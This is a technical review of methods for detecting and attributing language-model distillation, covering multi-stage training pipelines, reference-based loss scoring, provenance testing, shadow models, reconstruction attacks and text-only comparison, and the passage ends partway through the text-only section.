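# Detecting and attributing model distillation when a model had several teachers and training stages

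## Distillation, teachers and training stages

Distillation is training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique began as a way to compress a large neural network into a small one. Developers of large language models now use it mostly to pass on abilities such as step-by-step reasoning, at a fraction of what those abilities cost to develop. A finished model contains no record of its teachers, so an auditor has to infer them from the model's behaviour. This is hard because a modern model goes through many rounds of training, and other models may be used in any of them.

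*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure for distilling language models. A developer collects prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, say a few thousand maths problems, and sends them to the teacher $T$. The developer pairs each prompt with the teacher's response to form a dataset $\{(x_i, T(x_i))\}$, then trains the student on it, which makes the student more likely to give similar responses to similar prompts. Training an existing model further on given prompts and responses in this way is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made the public model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on responses from its own much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

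Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs to train competing models and have reported attempts to collect outputs for that purpose (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*). An audit can therefore help determine whether a developer broke the terms of service and who is accountable. Audits also matter to people who use the student model, since a student can pick up its teacher's errors and biases along with its abilities.

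### Training on text and training on probabilities

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then selects one. The finished text contains only the selected tokens. If the teacher gave "therefore" 60% and "so" 35%, and the software selected "therefore", a student that trains on the probabilities can learn that "so" was also likely, while a student that trains on the text sees only "therefore". *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) accordingly distinguishes direct logit distillation (logits are the raw scores behind the probabilities) from training on datasets that another model generated.

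*Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering work, gives a recent example of training on probabilities. Its developers merged the abilities of four specialised teachers into one student. The student writes a response, the system passes it to the teacher responsible for that type of task, and the student's probabilities then move towards the teacher's at every token. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, keeps the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and lumps everything else into one remainder:

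$$\text{loss}=\sum_{i=1}^{32}a_i\log\frac{a_i}{b_i}+a_{\text{rest}}\log\frac{a_{\text{rest}}}{b_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to the $i$-th of the 32 tokens, and $a_{\text{rest}}$ and $b_{\text{rest}}$ are the total probabilities they assign to all other tokens. The loss is zero when the student matches the teacher on all 32 tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialist teachers and took far less information from each, only the log probability that the teacher assigned to each token the student generated.

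In both cases the student wrote the text, so there are no teacher responses for an auditor to find traces of. But this kind of training needs the teacher's probabilities, which a developer can get from its own models and from models with public weights. A customer who buys answers over the internet usually gets only text. Disputes between companies therefore tend to be about text, and Rawat's and Jang's groups both define distillation as SFT on a teacher's responses.

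### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed a model enormous amounts of data to produce what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a "base model". Post-training covers everything that then refines the base model for use, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Preference optimization trains the model towards responses that people, or other models, preferred over alternatives. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. These categories overlap. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model on human preferences and then optimizes the language model against it, and direct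 preference optimization, which turns the same preferences into a supervised objective. When an answer can be checked, as in maths or code, the check itself can supply the reward.

The textbook order is pretraining, SFT, preference optimization, and then reinforcement learning, but developers follow it loosely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, starts with SFT, continues with six stages for reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and ends with RLHF. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models documents six openly released models, the largest of which went through post-training in nearly the reverse order. After pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens and "mid-training" on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, the team trained five separate experts by reinforcement learning, merged them into one model, and finished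 with SFT. The 7-billion-parameter model had a short round of preference optimization after SFT, the 32-billion-parameter model had no reinforcement learning, and the smallest model skipped SFT. Knowing that a model underwent SFT is therefore little help in working out what training came afterwards.

Outside models contributed throughout. These are some of the uses that the K2 Team documents:

| Stage | Outside model | What it did |
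|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) and GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | Generated worked solutions to maths problems: 800 billion and 424 billion tokens |
| Pretraining | GPT-OSS-120B | Rewrote the Qwen3 solutions as study guides and dialogues: about 2 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Alibaba) | Generated 2.3 million records of an agent solving coding tasks |
| Preparing reinforcement learning | GPT-OSS-120B | Scored code changes, to filter out those unsuitable as coding tasks |
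| Reinforcement learning | GPT-OSS-120B | Judged answers to maths and science questions |
| SFT | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) and Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Generated most of the tasks and demonstrations |

### What an outside model can contribute

The table contains four roles. A model that generates data writes the responses that the student later trains on, which is the plain case of a teacher. A model that rewrites data rewords existing text. When K2-Horizon trains on a Qwen3 solution that GPT-OSS has turned into a dialogue, it is unclear which model is the teacher, because the wording comes from GPT-OSS and the mathematics from Qwen3. An auditor who looks at style might well detect only GPT-OSS.

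An outside model used as a filter decides which existing examples stay in the dataset. One used as a judge scores what the student wrote, and those scores guide the student's training. A model can do either job without writing any of the training data, so neither role makes it a teacher in the sense used here (a model whose outputs serve as training data), although both can affect the result.

In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced such relationships through the public documentation of four model releases. They call a dependency direct if it affects the model's training or weights, which includes filtering, and indirect if it only influences the developers' decisions, as an evaluation might. They found 350 documented links through operations on data and 28 through inherited weights. A model used for filtering can be several steps removed from the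 model being trained. For example, SmolLM3 trained on web pages about mathematics selected by a classifier, which had learned from ratings by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. SmolLM3's own documentation does not list Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a source.

Adhikesaven and colleagues think that roles such as generation, filtering and judging leave little or no trace in a model's parameters. This is plausible for filtering and judging but looks too pessimistic for generation, since Rawat and colleagues could identify the right teacher for nearly every student in their controlled experiments. Generated text also contains patterns that students can reproduce. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote programming tasks for K2-Horizon, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The K2 Team removed the sign-off before training, but subtler patterns are harder to remove because they go unnoticed.

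### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Was this model distilled from that one?" can stand for any of these:

- Was the model distilled from any of the candidates at all? This is distillation detection, and "none of them" is a possible answer.
- Which candidate was the teacher? This is teacher identification, and it takes for granted that the teacher is among the candidates.
- Which set of models served as teachers? For the SFT stage of K2-Horizon, naming Kimi K3 alone would be half an answer.
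- Is the model a modified copy of another model's weights? This is a question about model provenance.

Confusing detection with identification produces false accusations, because a method that ranks candidates always puts one of them on top, even if none had anything to do with the student. Confusing a model's teacher with the source of its weights is perhaps more common. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has weights descended from Qwen2.5-Math-7B but was trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1, so either is a truthful answer to where the model "comes from."

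Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test for the question about weights. They have in mind a startup that downloads another company's model, fine-tunes it lightly and claims to have pretrained it from scratch. Their premise is that fine-tuning changes a model only a little, so that the copy still behaves much like the original even on prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning. The test needs nothing but the ability to query the models:

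1. Draw random short prompts, leaving out those with an obvious continuation. ("To be or not to" is useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".)
2. Record the first token that each model produces, and compute the share $\mu$ of prompts on which the suspected copy agrees with the suspected original.
3. Compute the same share $\mu_i$ for a set of control models that are certainly not ancestors of the suspected copy.
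4. Conclude that the model is a copy only if $\mu$ is significantly higher than every single $\mu_i$.

In an invented example, the suspect agrees with the original on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. The standard test for comparing two proportions puts this gap at nearly seven standard errors, far too large for chance. Using many controls makes it more likely that some comparison looks significant by accident, so the paper applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls and an overall error rate of 5%, the smallest p-value has to fall below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

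On two collections that together held more than 600 models, the test reached 90–95% precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and 80–90% recall (the share of real copies that it found). The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the evaluation mostly assumes that the developer is not trying to evade the test. The test can miss a copy that has been heavily fine-tuned. It can also miss a copy when controls descend from the same original, because they raise the value that $\mu$ has to exceed.

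The test does not carry over to distillation, even though it too looks only at outputs. It checks whether two models still share most of their behaviour, as a copy and its original should. A distilled student starts from its own weights and imitates its teacher mainly on the kind of prompt it was trained on. On random fragments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would probably still resemble Qwen. Nikolić and colleagues also list similar training data as a cause of false positives, whereas an auditor looking for distillation is trying to detect training data that came from a particular model.

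### Loss and membership inference

Many distillation tests rest on a simple measurement: how probable does the student find a piece of the teacher's text? The usual measure is the average negative log-likelihood, which is also the loss that SFT minimises. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens, model $M$ has the loss

$$\ell_M(x,y)=-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_M(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing, and an improbable token adds a lot.

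Suppose a teacher often writes "Let me verify" before it gives an answer, and count each word as one token. Before distillation, the student assigns the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is the average, 1.07. After distillation, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.44. Most of the drop comes from "verify", whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

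Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data, usually on the ground that models have a lower loss on text they trained on. But a low loss can have other causes, such as the text being easy for any model to predict. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which most methods did little better than chance on pretraining data.

The prompts used for distillation are normally secret, so an auditor sends their own prompts to each candidate teacher and measures the student's loss on the responses. The student may never have trained on any of those exact responses. The auditor is testing whether the student assigns unusually high probability to one candidate's way of writing, and can combine evidence from hundreds of responses instead of relying on one.

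### The case that most tests assume

Rawat and colleagues validated their method in what they call the canonical setting, where at most one of the candidates is a teacher, the student trained on that teacher's responses by SFT, and SFT was the last stage of training. Each condition makes the auditor's job easier. With one teacher, one candidate should stand out. SFT directly lowers the student's loss on the teacher's responses. Because SFT came last, no later training has shifted the student's probabilities.

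Jang and colleagues write the general case as a chain,

$$S^{(0)}\rightarrow S^{(1)}\rightarrow\cdots\rightarrow S^{(L)}$$

in which $S^{(0)}$ is the student just before distillation, $S^{(1)}$ the student just after it, and $S^{(L)}$ the model that the auditor gets to examine. The simple case is $L=1$. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fits it well. The largest K2-Horizon model does end with SFT, but on data from two main teachers, after other outside models had already written trillions of tokens of its pretraining data. In the *Rufus-Air* recipe seven further stages follow SFT, and if a teacher's responses went into that first stage, an auditor would have to find their traces underneath all seven.

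## Testing a student by its token probabilities

An auditor with access to the student's token probabilities can measure how far training has moved the student towards each candidate teacher's way of writing. Rawat and colleagues' method, which Jang and colleagues call DistillDetect, compares the student with a reference checkpoint, an earlier version of the same model, ideally from just before distillation. In the simple case, where one teacher supplied the data for a final round of SFT, the method almost always ranks that teacher first. But it needs a suitable reference checkpoint and text from the teacher that resembles what the student trained on.

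### Scoring the change in loss

The auditor starts with a student $S$, a reference checkpoint $R$ and a candidate pool, which is the set of possible teachers $T_1,\dots,T_K$. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Choose probe prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the prompts on which to compare the models. They need not be the ones that the developer used.
2. Send every probe prompt to every candidate and keep the responses. Rawat and colleagues cut each response off at 2,048 tokens, so that its length would not give the teacher away.
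3. Compute the loss of every response twice, once under the student and once under the reference.
4. Subtract one loss from the other, average over the prompts, and rank the candidates.

The score for candidate $k$ is

$$f_k=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell_S\big(x_i,T_k(x_i)\big)-\ell_R\big(x_i,T_k(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell_S$ and $\ell_R$ are the losses under the student and the reference. The minus sign makes a fall in loss count as a positive score, and the candidate with the highest score is the presumed teacher.

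In this procedure, the student and the reference only assign probabilities to text that the candidates generated. An API that reports probabilities only for a model's own output is therefore not enough, and in practice the auditor needs public weights or the developer's cooperation. From the candidates, the auditor needs only text.

Here is an invented example with two candidates:

| Text | Loss under the reference | Loss under the student | Score $f$ |
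|---|---|---|---|
| A's responses | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| B's responses | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

An auditor using the reference-based score would choose A, because A's text became much more probable during the training in question. The student's loss on that text is 0.30 lower than the reference's. Since the loss is a logarithm, this means that the student gives each token about 35% more probability than the reference did, on average (geometric mean). For B's text the increase is about 5%. An auditor who looked only at the student's loss would choose B, because the loss is lower on B's text (0.90 against 1.10), but that text was already easy to predict before the training.

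B's score is still positive, as expected, because training on one model's maths solutions makes maths solutions in general more probable, whoever wrote them. A positive score alone is therefore weak evidence, and the candidates' scores have to be compared with each other.

Rawat and colleagues also rank candidates by sorting each one's scores from highest to lowest, comparing the candidates' scores at each rank, and counting how often each candidate wins. Suppose A scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 on three prompts and B scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.0. A wins on two of the three prompts, but after sorting it wins all three comparisons (0.5 against 0.4, 0.3 against 0.2, 0.1 against 0.0). The sorted count shows which candidate has higher scores overall, even if it doesn't win on every prompt.

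### Why some text is easy for every model

The subtraction comes from research on membership inference. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, argued that existing tests raised so many false alarms because they ignored how difficult each example was. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) likewise describes how a single cut-off on the loss cannot separate easy texts that the model never saw from texts it trained on.

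Watson and colleagues corrected for difficulty by training other models on similar data and subtracting their average score:

$$s^{\text{cal}}(h,z)=s(h,z)-\mathbb E_g\,[s(g,z)]$$

Here $s(h,z)$ is the score of example $z$ under the model $h$ the auditor is investigating, and $g$ is a typical model trained on the same kind of data. If $z$ is merely easy, both terms are high and the difference is small.

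The correction helped modestly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, where it raised the AUC of a loss-based test from 0.676 to 0.731. The AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that a random training example scores higher than a random one outside the training set, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the related CIFAR-100, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.911 to 0.903.

An auditor looking for distillation can often use the student's own ancestor as a better reference, because it has the same pretraining and usually the same tokeniser. Subtracting the ancestor's loss from the student's cancels nearly everything except the effect of the training between the two.

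### The controlled experiment

Rawat and colleagues tested the method on students with known teachers by fine-tuning four small models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-3-4B-PT, and the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The teachers were Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B. The prompts came from one of two collections of maths and reasoning problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 (OMI) and s1, and each student trained on roughly 1,000 responses for three passes.

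Of the resulting 24 combinations, Rawat and colleagues kept the 19 whose students improved on both maths benchmarks. An auditor has little interest in a distillation that teaches the student nothing, but excluding those cases may also have removed some of the harder ones. The candidates were the three teachers and Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of the students.

The table shows how often each method identified the right teacher. The maths probes came from whichever collection the student had not trained on, and the code probes were programming tasks.

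| Method | Maths probes | Code probes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-based score | 100% | 100% |
| Student's loss alone | 10.5% | 36.8% |
| Min-k | 10.5% | 36.8% |
| Loss adjusted for compressibility | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Overlap of short word sequences | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 42.1% | 36.8% |
| Similarity of response length | 36.8% | 42.1% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Min-k uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, on the theory that a text the model trained on should contain few very improbable tokens. The compressibility adjustment uses the text's compressed size as a rough measure of how predictable the text is. The three similarity methods compare the student's writing with the candidates' writing and need no probabilities.

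With maths probes, the student's loss alone identified the right teacher for only 2 of the 19 students, which is worse than guessing. The mistake is the same as in the invented example. If one candidate's text has a low loss under every model, the method picks that candidate whoever the teacher was. The recurring figure of 36.8% also fits this explanation, because Llama-3.3 taught 7 of the 19 students and a method that always answered "Llama" would be right that often. Rawat and colleagues report that the baselines performed well only on Llama's students and failed on those of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS.

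Reversing the measurement does not solve the problem. Rawat and colleagues also had the students write responses and measured how probable those responses were under each candidate teacher. Attribution by plain likelihood was correct for all of Llama's students, a third of Qwen3's and none of GPT-OSS's. This method also requires token probabilities from the teacher, which an outside auditor often can't get.

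In the reference-based test, the true teacher of every student won far more comparisons than the 25% expected by chance, with p-values from $3.5\times10^{-71}$ down to $3.9\times10^{-121}$, so a few lucky probes do not explain the result. The smallest p-value corresponds to winning all 200 comparisons when the chance of winning each is one in four. But the null hypothesis that all four candidates are equally likely to win is very weak. A candidate can get a tiny p-value just by resembling the student more than the other three do, so these p-values do not prove that the candidate was the teacher.

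### How little training leaves a trace

Rawat and colleagues also saved a copy of a Qwen2.5-1.5B student every 16 examples during distillation, or once per training step. After 16 examples all scores were exactly zero, because the learning rate starts near zero and the student had not changed yet. After 32 examples, when the weights had in effect been updated only once, the true teacher ranked first for all three teachers tested.

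This striking result depends on an unusually clean comparison. The reference was the exact model that distillation started from, so those few examples were the only difference between it and the student. In a real audit, the reference may be months older, and the difference will include everything else the developer did in the meantime. Thirty-two responses from a teacher would presumably be undetectable among millions of other training examples. The experiment shows that the measurement is sensitive to the direction of training, but not how large a share of the training data must come from a teacher for an auditor to notice.

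### Seven released students of DeepSeek-R1

Controlled students are small, and the researchers testing the method know exactly how those students were trained. Rawat and colleagues therefore tested it on seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1: the six R1-Distill models that DeepSeek released, which have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and the research model s1.1-32B. They did not know which prompts DeepSeek had used for its six models or how it had filtered the responses. The ten candidate teachers included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B and OpenAI's o1 and o3. The reference for each student was the model it had started from.

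R1 ranked first for all seven students with both sets of maths probes. On the OMI probes it won 97.2% of the sorted comparisons, compared with 10% expected by chance.

The reference helped even without probabilities. When Rawat and colleagues measured the overlap of short word sequences, they identified the teacher in a third of cases from the student's text alone, and in every case after correcting for the reference. The share of individual comparisons that were correct rose less, from 49.5% to 56.8%. Much of the method's strength seems to come from comparing the student before and after training, and likelihood seems to be mainly a more precise way to measure the difference.

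All seven models in this test have the same teacher, R1, so a method that tended to favour R1 regardless of the true teacher would also appear to succeed. The controlled experiment partly addresses this weakness, since the method told three different teachers apart there, but R1 was not among them.

For distillation detection, Rawat and colleagues add a threshold on the margin between the best-scoring candidate and the runner-up, to decide whether it is large enough to accuse anyone.

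### When the reference is a poor match

Everything depends on what the subtraction leaves over. To see how much the choice of reference matters, Rawat and colleagues took students built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tried four different references:

| Reference | Accuracy when Llama-3.3-70B was the teacher | Accuracy when GPT-OSS-120B was the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (the true starting point) | 100% | 100% |
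| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |

Using a reference of a different size and an earlier generation did no harm, but it mattered whether the reference had gone through instruction tuning, the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. If the reference is a base model, the difference between it and the student includes all of Meta's instruction tuning as well as the distillation. That tuning presumably made the student write more like other Llama assistants, which would rank Llama-3.3 first whoever the teacher was. If so, the 100% in the lower half of the middle column is correct only because Llama-3.3 happened to be the teacher.

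An auditor can't detect this failure from the output, because the ranking looks no less certain than usual. An auditor can try several references and see whether the ranking changes, and in this case the disagreement would have exposed the problem. But some developers publish no earlier checkpoint, which limits the choice of references. For GPT-OSS, Rawat and colleagues had to use the much older GPT-2 XL, and they regard the result as highly uncertain. An earlier checkpoint can also be too recent. If it had already trained on the teacher's responses, subtracting its loss removes the change that the auditor is looking for.

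### When the auditor's text differs from the training text

The method assumes that the text the developer got from the teacher closely resembles the text the auditor gets from it. A developer can break that assumption without trying to hide anything.

By default, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct organises maths solutions under headings such as "## Step 1". Rawat and colleagues found these headings in all 200 responses they checked, about seven per response. But a prompt template written for OpenMathInstruct makes Llama answer in a different style. Rawat and colleagues used this template to distil four students from Llama, then probed them with ordinary prompts. The method identified the right teacher for only two of the four.

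Their remedy was to show each candidate a few of the student's own prompts and responses before asking the probe question, so that every candidate would answer in something like the student's style. This raised the accuracy from 50% to 75%. The idea is sensible, but this is thin evidence that it works. With four students, the improvement amounts to one more correct attribution, and the share of individual comparisons that favored the true teacher rose only from 65.9% to 67.1%.

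Hiding the teacher's reasoning lowers the test's accuracy far more. A reasoning model such as R1 writes out its intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. When Rawat and colleagues kept only R1's final answers, the test's accuracy on R1's students fell from 100% to zero. R1 won 0.5% of the individual comparisons, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

The lengths of the texts help explain this. On the OMI prompts, R1's full responses averaged 3,578 words, of which the final answer made up 225, so nearly everything the students learned to imitate was reasoning. Because the auditor's copies stopped at 2,048 tokens, a typical R1 response in the successful tests probably contained no final answer. R1's students had also learned to reason at length before answering, so a bare answer straight after the question may well have become less probable than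 it was under the reference, which would explain why R1 did worse than chance.

The method can work without reasoning traces. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct writes none, and the method identified its students perfectly in the controlled experiment. The problem arises when the teacher text available to the auditor differs from the text the student trained on. Some providers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. A developer who bought responses from such a provider would have received the same summaries as the auditor, so the two texts could still match. They would not match if the developer had somehow obtained full traces that the auditor cannot see.

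The choice of probe prompts can also create a mismatch. When Jang and colleagues repeated Rawat and colleagues' test on two of the R1-Distill models with probes from everyday conversation, they could identify neither model with one collection of prompts and only one of the two with another, even though they used the correct references. In Rawat and colleagues' own tests, code probes worked almost as well as maths probes, perhaps because both call for step-by-step solutions. An auditor should therefore probe a student on the kind of task that it seems to have learned from a teacher.

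### A possible trace of o1 in unusual characters

The reasoning of OpenAI's o1 is hidden, so Rawat and colleagues tried using the typographical characters in its output instead. They stored each o1 response in two versions. The Unicode version keeps characters such as the bullet "•", and the ASCII version replaces each with a code (`\u2022` for the bullet). The content is identical, so if the student's loss has fallen more on one version than the other, the difference must come from the characters themselves.

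They fine-tuned four students on o1's answers and summarised reasoning, then scored 100 o1 responses in both versions. The ASCII version scored worse with all four students, by 0.057 to 0.073. Among nine models that presumably weren't trained on o1's outputs, the largest gap in the same direction was 0.037, for Gemma-3-12B-it.

The separation is less clear than it looks, because another of the nine, Gemma-2-9B-it, had a gap of 0.073 in the opposite direction. Models without any o1 training can evidently differ by as much as the supposed signal, although none of these did so in the suspicious direction. Rawat and colleagues treat the test as a cue rather than standalone evidence, which seems right.

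### Other methods and the access they need

An auditor who has no usable reference, or who has the student's full weights, can consider other methods. They differ mainly in what the auditor must have:

| Method | Access to the student | Material from the teacher | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-based detection | Token probabilities | Responses to new prompts | Token probabilities from an earlier checkpoint |
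| Shadow models | Token probabilities, or the most likely token at each position | Reasoning traces for prompts on which the student trained | Training a large set of comparison models |
| Active reconstruction (ADRA) | Weights, in order to train a copy | The suspected training texts themselves | Reinforcement learning |
| Synthetic inputs (image models) | Weights | Outputs obtained through an API | Depends on the type of model |

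### Training comparison models

*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) replaces the earlier checkpoint with models that the auditor trains. The method needs prompts that the student trained on. The teacher's owner might find these in its logs, if it can tell which customer collected the data. The auditor fine-tunes many copies of a base model. It trains half of them, the distilled shadow models, on the teacher's reasoning traces for those prompts, and the other half, the independent shadow models, on reference answers that did not come from the teacher. The auditor can then check which group the student resembles.

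For each prompt $i$, the auditor measures how probable a model finds the teacher's trace, $g_i$, and fits a normal distribution to the values from each group. The evidence from that prompt is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\lambda_i=\log\frac{p(g_i\mid\text{distilled})}{p(g_i\mid\text{independent})}$$

and the auditor adds these up over all prompts. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the average log-probability per token is −0.80 for the distilled models and −1.00 for the independent ones, that both groups have a standard deviation of 0.30, and that the suspect scores −0.85. Then $\lambda_i$ is 0.11, which favours distillation by a factor of only 1.12. One such prompt is nearly worthless, but 500 like it add up to about 56.

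Chen and Du tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher, Llama-3.2-3B as the base for the suspects, 500 prompts, and 50 shadow models of each kind. With a single prompt, the test only weakly separated distilled models from independent ones (AUC 0.67), but with all 500 it separated them perfectly. Because the prompts do not provide independent evidence, the auditor cannot treat the sum as a literal probability and instead compares the suspect's sum with those of the independent shadow models. With 50 of these models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

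The perfect separation comes from favourable conditions. The suspects went through the same training procedure as the shadow models, and the auditor knew their prompts. Chen and Du list both as limitations, along with the cost of training so many models. I would add another if the test were used in a court case rather than a feasibility study. The independent models learned reference answers, so the main comparison does not include students of other reasoning models. A student of DeepSeek-R1 might also assign a higher probability to Qwen's reasoning than those independent models do. To distinguish such a model from a student of Qwen, an auditor would also want shadow models distilled from rival teachers.

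### Training the student to reconstruct its data

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of the student further, whereas all the methods so far leave the student unchanged. The method, called the Active Data Reconstruction Attack (ADRA), is based on the premise that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already has in its weights, so a model should learn to reproduce a text more easily if it trained on that text before.

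For distillation, it works like this:

1. Give a copy of the student a problem and let it write 16 solutions.
2. Compare each solution with the suspected training text, by measures such as how many word sequences they share, and reward the closer ones.
3. Update the copy by reinforcement learning and repeat.
4. Let the trained copy write new solutions, and score the suspected text by how closely they match it.

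Rewarding the copy for matching one particular text could teach it that text. Yin and colleagues therefore also compare each solution with alternative texts, and base the reward on whichever text it matches best. In the distillation test, the two texts for each problem were traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had trained on only one teacher's traces. If it had trained on R1's, its solutions should become more like R1's trace.

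These are the AUROC values, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Student of DeepSeek-R1 | Student of Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| ADRA | 98.4 | 85.2 |
| Sampling solutions without further training | 90.4 | 80.8 |
| Min-K%++ (a refinement of Min-k) | 70.6 | 81.7 |
| Loss relative to a reference model | 70.0 | 79.3 |
| Min-k | 55.7 | 71.9 |
| Student's loss alone | 55.1 | 69.8 |

(The running text of the paper gives 97.0 and 86.9 for ADRA, but the improvements that it states over other methods agree with the values in the table.)

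Loss relative to a reference has an AUROC of only 70.0 here, although nearly the same measurement identified R1's students without error in Rawat and colleagues' tests. The two results differ because the AUROC measures how well the score sorts individual texts, whereas Rawat and colleagues pooled all the probes to reach one verdict per student. A weak preference on each text can add up to a reliable verdict on the teacher, as it did for Chen and Du. ADRA is much better at judging individual texts, but an auditor who only wants to identify the teacher may not need that.

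It is also unclear what ADRA detects in this test. Every text the student had not seen came from the other teacher, so ADRA could have succeeded by detecting R1's style in the student, even if the student remembered no specific traces. Testing new R1 traces that the student never trained on would separate these explanations. If they scored as high as the traces it did train on, ADRA would be a poor test of whether a given text was in the training data but a more practical way to identify a teacher, since the auditor would no longer need the original texts.

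R1 may have scored higher than Gemini partly because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's output already resembled R1's more closely than Gemini's. Yin and colleagues noticed this resemblance, so they used a lower learning rate when distilling from R1.

### Comparing image models on synthetic inputs

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for image models. It assumes that the auditor has the student's weights and can query the candidate teachers, but has no training data or earlier checkpoint. The main difficulty is finding inputs on which a student and its teacher behave alike in a way that other models don't.

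For image classifiers, the auditor trains a generator to produce synthetic images that the student classifies with confidence. The images must also match statistics about the training images that are stored in the student's network, which keeps them from becoming meaningless noise. The auditor then shows the images to the student and to each candidate teacher, and picks the candidate whose class probabilities are closest to the student's.

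With 100 synthetic images and this measure of closeness, the method identified the right teacher for 87% of students on CIFAR-10 (four candidates) and 75% on the larger ImageNet collection (three candidates). A variant that compares the pattern of outputs over the whole set of images reached 89% and 79%, respectively.

Text-to-image models can be tested without a generator. Shi and colleagues gave the student and each candidate teacher an empty prompt and compared the resulting pictures. In a test with ten public students, this method identified the teacher 89% of the time with one picture and every time with 50. It works partly because developers often leave out the prompt during training, so the models learn what to draw without one. Both models must also start from the same random noise, which a commercial image service may not let its customers control.

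The classifier experiments are useful for another reason: they show what happens as the teacher's influence weakens. The students in those experiments trained on a weighted mixture,

$$\text{loss}=(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{error on the true labels}+\lambda\cdot\text{distance from the teacher's output}$$

so that $\lambda=0$ means no distillation and $\lambda=1$ means pure imitation. Below about $\lambda=0.5$, a student could be as close to an independently trained model with its own architecture as it was to its teacher, or even closer, and the method failed. Architecture and shared training data produce resemblance too, and a weak teacher does not stand out against it. An earlier checkpoint would help to remove that background, but this method does without one.

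Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work. The method for classifiers would need substantial changes to work on them. Text consists of separate tokens, which a generator cannot adjust as smoothly as pixels, and language models do not normally store the kind of statistics that keep the synthetic images realistic.

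## Testing a student by its text alone

Reference-based detection needs token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint, and a model available only through an API may offer neither. The auditor can then only send the same prompts to the student and every candidate teacher and compare the answers. It is hard to find features of the answers that depend on which models taught the student, and not just on the prompt.

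### Why shared words are a weak clue

Jang and colleagues show four models' answers to a question about 18 vases of nine flowers, where a third of the vases have three wilted flowers each. All four models correctly answer that 144 flowers are still fresh, and they often use the words "vases" and "wilted" because those words are in the question. Counting shared words would mostly show that the models answered the same question.

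The answers differ much more in form. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct put its working under headings such as "## Step 1". Qwen-3-8B wrote in a conversational style, beginning with "Okay, let me try to figure out this problem". GPT-OSS-120B wrote short notes without articles ("Thus answer: 144 fresh flowers"), and Gemma-3-27B began by defining symbols.

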